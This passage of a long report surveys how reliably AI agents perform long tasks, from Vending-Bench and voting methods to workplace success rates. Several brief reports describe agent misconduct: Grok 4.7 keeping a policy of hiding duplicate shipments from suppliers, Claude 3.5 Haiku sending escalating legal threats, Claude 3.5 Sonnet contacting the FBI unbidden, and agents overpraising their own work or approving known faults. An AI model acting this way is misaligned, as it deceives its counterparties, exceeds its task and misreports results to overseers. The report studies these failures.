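Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person on average, but in its worst run it didn't sell a single item. The person's single run isn't enough to tell how much human results vary, though the person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they tried.

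The failures usually began when the agent assumed, on the morning of the delivery date a supplier had given, that the goods had already arrived. It told its sub-agent, a second model that handled the physical work, to stock the machine, and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

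These runs look like self-conditioning, since each message repeats or escalates the ones before it. But Backlund and Petersson didn't replace the bad messages with better ones, as Sinha and colleagues did, so they can't show that the messages kept the agent from recovering. Few runs recovered. In one that did, Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped running its business and wrote hundreds of messages of complaints and stories about itself. It then used the date on an old email to infer that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, and began selling again.

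Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents broke down when their context became full. Across nine models, they compared the average day the 30,000-token context filled up with the average day sales stopped. The correlation was only 0.17, and they conclude that a growing input can't be the sole explanation. However, this result depends heavily on one model, as leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro raises the correlation to 0.81.

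The timing of the best model's failure is stronger evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context was full after 51 days on average, but its sales stopped after 102. The amount of text in its context didn't change between those points, so something else must have made sales stop, perhaps what the text contained. Length may still matter, since GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

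Odd behavior also occurred outside simulations. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that a version of Claude ran in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, and at one point the model's output described it as a human wearing a blue blazer.

### Vending-Bench 2

The test's successor is longer and harder. A run covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page from Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson developed the test. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds, but agents have better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

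The table combines leaderboard results, averaged over five runs per model, with newer results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), averaged over six.

| Model | Average balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Andon Labs reports that the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance. In the original test, all the models used their tools much less after about 120 days. Results also vary less than they did in that test, although Claude Opus 5's margin is still 19% of its average, compared with about 7% for GPT-6 Astra.

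These models are still far from running the business well. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. But a model can earn less without breaking down. Andon Labs found that the best models also stand out for getting good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by searching for better suppliers.

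### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If one early mistake can change the rest of a run, repeated runs of the same task should go wrong in different ways. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent models' errors are. The idea comes from an essay by co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who challenged the assumption that a superintelligent AI would pursue one goal consistently, since people are intelligent but often inconsistent and self-defeating.

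The researchers ran each model at least 30 times per question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has an error-incoherence of 0. If it instead picks the right option in 60% of runs and the same wrong option in the other 40%, its error-incoherence is 60% under the Brier score, one of the paper's three error measures.

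Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Every frontier model made less consistent errors on the questions with longer reasoning, in every type of task.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split each question's runs into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but errors were much less consistent in the longer one. Raising the models' reasoning budget, however, made errors slightly more consistent in all models except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling, since longer thinking doesn't seem to make errors less consistent by itself.

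Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to follow it steadily.

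Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI will fail more often through something like industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. The forum user RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing in part that the paper's measure of "incoherence" has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A model that is almost never wrong can score very high on incoherence if its few errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

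If the model in the earlier example improves from 60% to 95% correct, its error-incoherence also rises from 60% to 95%, even though a user would call it more dependable. This happens because its average answer moves towards the right one faster than its errors disappear. This effect can't explain the findings about reasoning length, however, because accuracy was lower on the questions that took longer, and lower accuracy would reduce error-incoherence in this example.

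RobertM also argues that the results on size lean the other way, since larger models in the Gemma 3 family made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of questions. He thinks that experiments on such models can't support forecasts about superintelligence, and that the paper largely ignores the possibility that an AI would hide its goals. But he accepts that the researchers could fairly have reported that inconsistency grows with task length.

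Another forum post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, also questions that finding. For many questions, a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. If so, longer runs would produce more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The comparison of shorter and longer runs doesn't rule this out.

One of the researchers replied to the first critique, agreeing with some of it and admitting that the writing overstated some implications for superintelligence. He suggested the name "cross-sample error-consistency" for what the team had measured. He added that the paper didn't study whether errors within a single run are related, which is the question behind self-conditioning. Errors can easily be related within each run but differ between runs, because a random slip early in a run can lead to many similar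 errors later in that run.

Hägele and colleagues' paper seems to conflict with METR's data on whether trying again helps. In METR's data, models usually get the same result on every run of a task. This apparent conflict arises partly because the two studies score programming differently. METR records only whether a run passed. Hägele and colleagues record which of a task's tests the program passed, so an agent that fails all 30 runs counts as inconsistent if it fails different tests each time, even though another attempt would probably not help its user.

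Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to multiple-choice questions did reduce variance, in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. The researchers point out that this is rarely practical for an agent acting in the real world, because it usually can't reset the world between attempts.

### Which effects remain in late 2026

The leading models now run a simulated business for a year without the breakdowns that were common in early 2025. The simplest form of self-conditioning is probably also rare among them, because they think before they answer, which was enough to prevent it in 2025. This does not show that they can drop a wrong assumption once they have acted on it.

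Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout a simulated year on Vending-Bench 2 that it was taking a test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs. The model recalled details of the benchmark's paper, and it took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also bargained weakly, placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and ranked twelfth, though it never broke down as older models did. Its suspicion was correct, and the report doesn't establish that it caused the low score.

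Written notes can preserve a bad decision in the same way, because an agent can keep following a rule it wrote down long after the original reasoning has left its context. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers.

Andon Labs also tests agents in real businesses. On November 30, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost between $18 and $503, and together they made 12 sales (Andon Labs, *Make Me a Million-Bench*). Most new businesses would lose money in their first three days, so these losses aren't evidence of breakdowns. Final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed, as *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, points out.

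The 2025 figures for conversations in which the user adds details gradually are a poor guide to the newest models, because the strongest models that Laban and colleagues tested were from the generation of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Progress since then may not have solved the problem, though. In that study, better models were more reliable when they got complete instructions, but they were about as unreliable as weaker ones when the details came gradually.

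## Methods for making long tasks dependable

An agent that makes one uncorrected error in a thousand steps will almost certainly fail at a task of a million steps. Developers can wait for models with lower error rates, or they can build systems that catch errors, keep the context short and divide the work. Such systems usually need many more model calls, and none catches every kind of error.

### Small steps and voting

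In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got a small model to complete more than a million consecutive steps without a mistake. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

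The system makes a separate call to the model for every move, each with a fresh context. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, both of which go into the next prompt.

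Software discards any reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because both are signs of faulty reasoning. Roughly 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Each remaining reply counts as a vote, and the software keeps sampling replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer. The chance that the right answer wins is then:

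step success = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The formula comes from comparing each sequence of votes that makes the right answer win with the same sequence after right and wrong votes are swapped. If k is 3, the right answer might win by four votes to one. Any particular order of those votes has probability p⁴(1 − p), and the swapped order has probability p(1 − p)⁴. The first is (p / (1 − p))³ times as likely as the second, and this ratio is the same for every other winning score. For any k, the odds that the right answer wins are therefore (p / (1 − p))^k.

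If p is 99%, a lead of three gives odds of 99³, or about 970,000 to 1, that a step is right, but only a 34% chance of getting all 1,048,575 steps right. A lead of four takes about one more vote per step and raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and the overall chance to 99%.

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead needed for 95% success on the whole task | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
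| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, a task a hundred times as long needs a lead one vote larger. The total cost of a task with s steps therefore grows in proportion to s × ln s.

The steps have to be small, however, because two votes count as the same answer only if they match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that, at 99% accuracy per move, asking for 100 moves per call would roughly double the cost of the whole task. Asking for 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000, because hardly any reply would get all 1,000 moves right.

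The actual run used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini with a lead of three and took more than three million calls. The researchers estimate that expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if those models had never made an error.

The method requires someone to know the plan in advance. Here the prompt contained the full strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The researchers acknowledge that a short program could also solve the puzzle almost instantly, but they chose it to test execution. They began testing planning separately on multiplication, where agents also voted on how to break each problem into parts. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

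### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

Five months earlier, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had made the same puzzle well known as one that models couldn't solve. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues asked reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 to write out the whole solution in one answer. Over 25 attempts at each size, the models did well on small puzzles, but accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight disks, which take 255 moves. Giving the models the algorithm didn't help. Near the point of collapse, they also began to use fewer tokens for thinking, although they had plenty left.

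Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments had tested the wrong thing. One objection, which is plainly right, is that some versions of another of the puzzles have no solution. People have to cross a river in a boat that holds three, which is impossible with six or more pairs of people. The models' failures on those versions therefore don't count against them.

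Lawsen also pointed out that models sometimes cut a long list of moves short on purpose. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked for a program instead of a list, several models wrote one that solved 15 disks, though he ran only a few trials. But running out of space can't explain the original result, because at about ten tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the full solution with 12 disks, and Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before that.

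Writing a program shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry out hundreds of moves without running code. When Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call for each move, error rates hardly changed as they added disks. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a model would have a 77% chance of completing 255 moves. The models in the earlier study did far worse, even though the individual moves were not too hard. They either made more errors as their answers got longer, as Sinha and colleagues' work on self-conditioning would suggest, or gave up early.

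The dispute matters less in practice, because an agent that can run code should write a program to do the task. Separate model calls and voting are more useful for steps that software can't do, such as judging whether each of 100,000 complaints mentions an injury.

### Errors that the voters share

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. If a model misreads one position the same way 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning. Requiring a lead of ten cuts that chance to under 2%, so more voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win. One such step in a million is enough to make the whole run fail.

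Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. In the million-step run, the first two votes were still both wrong on some steps. If errors had been independent, this should have happened only once or twice, but it happened much more often when the software accepted long replies and tried to repair bad formatting. Discarding such replies reduced these shared errors, which mattered more than the small gain in average accuracy.

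One step needed 18 votes. In the wrong replies the researchers published, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it thought disk 14 was on top instead of disk 2. Two of these replies proposed the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently, so the software counted them as separate answers and split the votes for that move.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, so that the votes depend less on one model's quirks. Models trained on similar data may still make the same mistake, and voting cannot supply a fact that is missing from the prompt.

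### Checking and retrying after each stage

Most work doesn't consist of tiny steps with answers that match exactly, so developers more often divide a project into stages, check the result of each, and have the agent retry any stage that fails. Unlike choosing among many finished attempts, this limits the work lost to an error to one stage.

Suppose a project has ten stages, an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, and a check catches 90% of failures without rejecting good work. If retries are independent, the results are as follows.

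| Where the check comes | Chance that accepted work is right | Average work, in full projects |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 11% | 1.0 |
| Only at the end | 55% | 5.1 |
| After every stage | 78% | 1.2 |

Checking every stage is more accurate than checking only at the end and uses far less compute, as long as the checks themselves use little. But this benefit depends on retries succeeding. In METR's data, models often fail the same task every time, and an agent that fails a stage because it lacks some knowledge will probably fail it again.

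The forum post *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar calculation for review. If a model makes a mistake 10% of the time, a second pass of equal accuracy should cut the error rate to about 1% at double the cost. The post adds that this doesn't always hold, because some work is much harder to check than to do. A model reviewing its own work may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

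An engineer at Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is mediocre, and that making a separate checker sceptical was easier than making an agent critical of its own work. He had a single agent build a program for making retro video games, then gave the same task to a planner, a builder and a checker. In the second setup, the builder and checker agreed in writing before each stage what would count as finished, and one stage had 27 criteria. The checker then clicked through the running program as a user would and scored it. If any score was below its threshold, the builder got a list of faults and tried again.

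The three agents cost more than 20 times as much as the single one. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the player. The three agents' program had a playable game, although the engineer got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. Each setup was run only once, and the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking.

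The checker was poor at first. It found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially, and the engineer had to revise its instructions several times. Even the improved version missed bugs in features it hadn't tested thoroughly.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the separate stages and ran the checker only at the end. The checker was no longer needed for programs that the new model could build well alone, but it still helped with the parts near the limit of the model's ability.

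### Compaction

*CompactionRL* (2026) describes a typical form of compaction. When the space left in the context window falls below a threshold, the agent summarizes its work so far. The scaffold then builds a new context from that summary and the most recent messages, which it keeps word for word. According to *Slipstream* (2026), this has become the dominant approach for long-running agents, and scaffolds usually do it well before the window is full because accuracy can decline before then.

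The agent has to write a summary every so often, but later calls take less compute because the context is shorter. However, the summary may leave out something the agent will need. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that the new context is then the agent's only record of its history, and that the next summary has to work from it. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries.

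*Current Limitations of LLMs* points out that summaries, like an agent's written notes, can also carry over old assumptions, which the model may struggle to question even when new evidence contradicts them.

The quality of an agent's summaries affects whether it completes its task. In one experiment, *CompactionRL* kept the same agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries, and this changed the agent's success rate. *CompactionRL* therefore trains agents to write summaries as part of the task.

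Such training is difficult because the reward usually comes only at the end. *RECAP* (2026) explains that the effect of one summary depends on many later actions and often on later summaries, so it is hard to tell from a success or failure which summary helped. *SuffiCE* (2026) calls existing methods of this kind "immature" and says they generalise poorly.

The alternative is to keep the original record outside the context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that logs every event in a session. The agent can fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action, so it can recover anything left out of the context. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) mentions related work in which researchers train agents to edit their own contexts and retrieve discarded material from an external memory. The agent still has to suspect that something is missing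 before it will look for it.

### Notes kept in files

Files offer a simpler form of external memory. A talk published by the conference organiser AI Engineer describes how an agent can turn a request such as "build a web browser" into files that later sessions can use. These files include a feature list, a progress report and a setup script, and they record whether each feature passes its tests. Git stores the code and records changes to it, so an agent can restore an earlier version.

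Reading these files takes some time at the start of every session, but no session has to contain the whole history. The test marks also make the notes more trustworthy than a summary, because a later session can rerun the tests to check whether features listed as finished work.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes one of the best-documented projects of this kind. In early 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions that a processor can run. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents produced 140 million tokens, 140 times the capacity of a million-token context window.

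The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor. It passes 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites that Carlini tried. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, so the improvement came from the model as well as the scaffold.

Every session began with an empty context, and the agents relied on progress files and lists of approaches that had already failed. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He writes that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks that rejected any change that broke existing features.

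Even with these checks, new features and fixes frequently broke existing functions as the project approached the limits of the model's ability. The programs the compiler produces also run slower than those from GCC, a widely used compiler, even when all of GCC's optimisations are turned off. The agents never got the compiler to produce small enough code for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, so it calls GCC for that stage. A user who saw only the 99% pass rate wouldn't know about these problems.

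### Separate agents for subtasks

Splitting a task among several agents keeps each agent's context short and lets the agents work at the same time. For example, a main agent can give a subagent one question and receive a short answer instead of the 50 pages the subagent read to find it. But the main agent depends on that answer, so if the subagent leaves out an important exception, the main agent has no indication that the exception exists.

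The work also has to divide into independent parts. Carlini's agents worked well in parallel while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 met the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini got them working separately again by compiling most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve those files, and each agent could search a different selection.

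In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports similar problems at Cursor, which makes programming tools. At first, agents of equal status claimed tasks through a shared file. They held on to tasks for too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents got only as much done as two or three. A different method of sharing tasks removed the resulting waits, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

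Cursor had more success when it gave agents separate roles. Planners study the code and create tasks, workers complete them without talking to each other, and at the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue. Hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. In another project, agents spent over three weeks converting Cursor's own code from one software framework to another. The new code passed Cursor's automatic checks, but Lin said it still needed careful review.

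More elaborate organisation didn't always help. Cursor removed an agent that was supposed to check quality and resolve conflicts because it caused more delays than it prevented. Carlini used no planner. His agents chose their own tasks, and Git prevented two of them from claiming the same one.

Newer models can run such teams themselves. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, reports that one main agent often managed 20 to 50 others and stayed coherent over billions of tokens. A single agent cost about $6 an hour at the speed the testers saw, so 50 would cost about $300 an hour. The report describes successful projects but doesn't include the number of failures, so how often such teams succeed is unknown from this evidence.

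### Recursive language models

A recursive language model reads a long input in pieces and never puts the whole text into one context. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The main model gets only basic information about the text, such as its length and opening. It then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call a model on each piece. The code saves the results in other variables, and only a short extract of anything it prints enters the main model's context.

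Because the calls are part of a program, a few lines of code can send thousands of passages to thousands of fresh contexts. An ordinary agent would have to write out each request. The program can also assemble an answer longer than the model could write in a single response.

The researchers compared several methods using GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini reading the pieces. Questions in BrowseComp-Plus require facts from several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model has to classify almost every line of the input and combine the results, and in OOLONG-Pairs it has to compare almost every pair of entries. CodeQA has questions about large collections of code.

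| Method | CodeQA (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, one level | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

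An ordinary coding agent that could open the input as a file did as well as the recursive model on the two tests with the longest inputs, so most of the gain on those tests evidently comes from keeping the text outside the context. Model calls on separate pieces of the input matter most in OOLONG-Pairs, where the input fits easily into GPT-5's window but requires too many comparisons for one pass.

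The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction because the researchers used the much weaker GPT-5 nano to write the summaries, in order to save money. OOLONG-Pairs also has only 20 questions.

The one-level recursive model cost 11 to 99 cents per question on average. A typical run cost less than giving GPT-5 the whole text, but a few runs in which the model struggled cost far more and raised the average. On OOLONG, the two-level version cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. A company using the method would need a spending limit for each question, which would leave some questions unanswered.

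The method also depends on how the main model divides the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on a set of long reasoning problems and found that the recursive version raised its overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. With hints about how to divide the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%.

Extra levels can also spread mistakes. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which makes more errors in its code than GPT-5, scored 48% on OOLONG with one level and 26% with two.

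In November, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) showed in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that training can improve this skill. They trained models only on short tasks and tested them on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. An ordinary model improved on the short tasks but much less on the long ones, while the recursive model improved on both. A longer input gives the recursive model more pieces to process, but each piece is about as difficult as before.

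The researchers also trained a 27-billion-parameter recursive model on artificial exercises. On eight difficult benchmarks, it scored 26.9% higher on average than the untrained model with the same scaffold, and used about half as many tokens. On tasks where the model had to understand every passage, the gains were smallest for scaffolds without separate calls, because searching for keywords can't replace reading the passages.

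### One long run or many fresh starts

All of these methods except compaction divide work among fresh contexts. If an agent's hazard rate really falls during a task, each fresh start reduces reliability somewhat. One objection to dividing the work is therefore that a single agent retrying the whole project would do better than a series of agents that each handle one stage.

The Weibull curve from the earlier section on accumulated errors provides a test of this argument. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a κ of 0.6, and the project would take a person 40 hours. The table assumes that a failed attempt uses as much work as a successful one. The last column also assumes that checks catch 90% of failures and that the agent retries until the work passes.

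| Division of the work | Success without checks | Work needed with perfect checks | Success with 90% checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 40-hour run | 20% | 197 hours | 72% |
| Four 10-hour stages | 6% | 80 hours | 68% |
| Forty 1-hour stages | 0.1% | 48 hours | 47% |

The objection is right that dividing the project is a serious mistake if the work is never checked. But if every stage ends with a perfect check, the objection is wrong, because a failure wastes one or ten hours instead of forty. Under the objection's assumptions, the single agent can retry, which already requires a check at the end, but the other agents can't retry after each stage.

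When checks are imperfect, it is best to divide a task into a moderate number of stages. Four stages are almost as likely to succeed as one long run and take about half the work. Forty stages take even less work, but there are 40 checks that could miss an error. This is why Meyerson and colleagues needed extremely reliable voting before they could divide a task into a million steps.

The calculation also assumes that the hazard rate really falls as an agent works. If the curve instead comes from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, dividing the work does less harm than the first column suggests. A fresh agent may even do better, because its context doesn't contain its predecessor's errors, but it may also lack something its predecessor learned and didn't write down.

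Evidence from practice on restarting agents is mixed and depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when it estimated that it was near its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, but starting a new agent with a written handover did. The problem disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic described the restarts as "dead weight". Cursor, which used GPT-5.2 for its longest projects, still needed regular restarts to keep its agents from drifting from their goals.

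## Reliability in real work compared with people

Several AI developers now track how often agents succeed at work that employees give them. These records are messier than benchmarks, because employees choose the tasks and usually don't give the same one to an agent twice. But the records include vague requests, badly documented code and goals that change partway through the task, which most tests leave out.

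### Delegated research at OpenAI

On November 18, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents finished, without anyone stepping in, an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

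Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in TechRadar that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. A manager who knew only the 46% average would trust agents too little to check training runs and too much to write complex inference code.

The success rate depends partly on which tasks researchers delegate, and that mix changed during the year. If agents succeed at half of routine tasks and a tenth of difficult ones, their overall success rate is 23% when a third of the delegated tasks are routine and 46% when nine tenths are. A shift that large is unlikely, but it could have produced the whole increase even if the agents hadn't improved. OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), found that researchers were delegating more high-level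 work over time, which would tend to lower the success rate.

The September report says OpenAI used a second AI agent to look for evidence of how each task had turned out and classify the result, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If OpenAI used the same method in November and left out a fifth of the tasks, the measured 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks could mean a true rate from 37% to 57%, depending on how the omitted tasks ended. The classifier can also be wrong. If it recognised every success but mistook a tenth of failures for successes, a measured 46% would mean a true rate of 40%.

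Agents do much better with human help. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved a human intervening at least once. If that was still true in October, agents finished over 70% of such tasks when researchers could step in, compared with 35% on their own. Some interventions may have been corrections, and others answers to questions a new colleague would also have asked.

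OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents' low success rates on much shorter tasks don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because the definition assumes human direction and doesn't specify how often the system must succeed without it.

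Researchers find the agents valuable despite the failures. Each day in October, agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months' access to frontier agents. Someone running several agents can tolerate many failures if they are easy to spot. But the researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment.

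### Google, Anthropic and Epoch AI

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind in October, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A contribution can be anything from a short hint to a major rewrite, so the 88% is not a failure rate for agents. Programmers also commonly review each other's changes, so much of their own work wouldn't count as unaided either.

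The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the time people would need for it, and Claude provides some of the ratings. The 26% is a share of all the work, so it depends on how much work staff assign to Claude as well as how often Claude succeeds.

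Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including planning research projects, coding, data analysis and graphic design, and applied the standards it expects of employees. In the October round, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best of the six models, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI could hand over a task only if a model scored 100%, and it would have rejected or sent back every piece of work these models produced.

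The models did better on clearly defined work than on open-ended work. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and asked to design a new graphic. It included too much information, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. A 65% score may therefore mean that a model met the easy criteria and missed the ones that take the most skill.

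One task did cross the threshold: Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI therefore removed that task from the test, which made the remaining test harder, and now partly automates it. This shows how a workplace can benefit from an agent that does one small task reliably, long before the agent can do the whole job.

In November, Epoch AI tested six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index. But the standard describes finished work. An employee's first draft may also miss some of the criteria, and a colleague would then ask for changes.

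Scores are much lower when testers deliberately choose difficult work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. The highest score was 12% at release on November 1 and had risen to 19.3% by November 26, when GPT-6.2 Astra led. Some failures were refusals caused by safety filters on certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. The finance and legal tasks give no partial credit by default, so a mostly correct contract analysis can score zero.

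### Work that calls for judgment

OpenAI's classifier and Epoch AI's criteria both need a way to tell whether the work is good. Telling is hardest for tasks whose results take months to judge or on which experts disagree. Reinforcement learning is also hard to apply to such tasks because it needs a reward that software can calculate.

Kinniment and colleagues at METR included two tasks of this kind in their November update, according to Newsroom America, which drew on an account in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

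According to the same account, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on test design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. This seems hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, but perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard of quality without being worth building and running. Although the models improved during the year, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

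Even in programming, a result can pass its tests and still be unusable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) therefore reviewed one randomly chosen submission per task by hand and compared these judgments with the scores from automatic tests. The reviewers asked whether a project could accept the code without substantial extra work, and looked for problems such as missing core functions and inadequate tests. A company that wants to know how much work an agent saves needs this stricter check, because someone has to do the extra work before anyone can use the code.

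### Naam's comparison of workplaces and benchmarks

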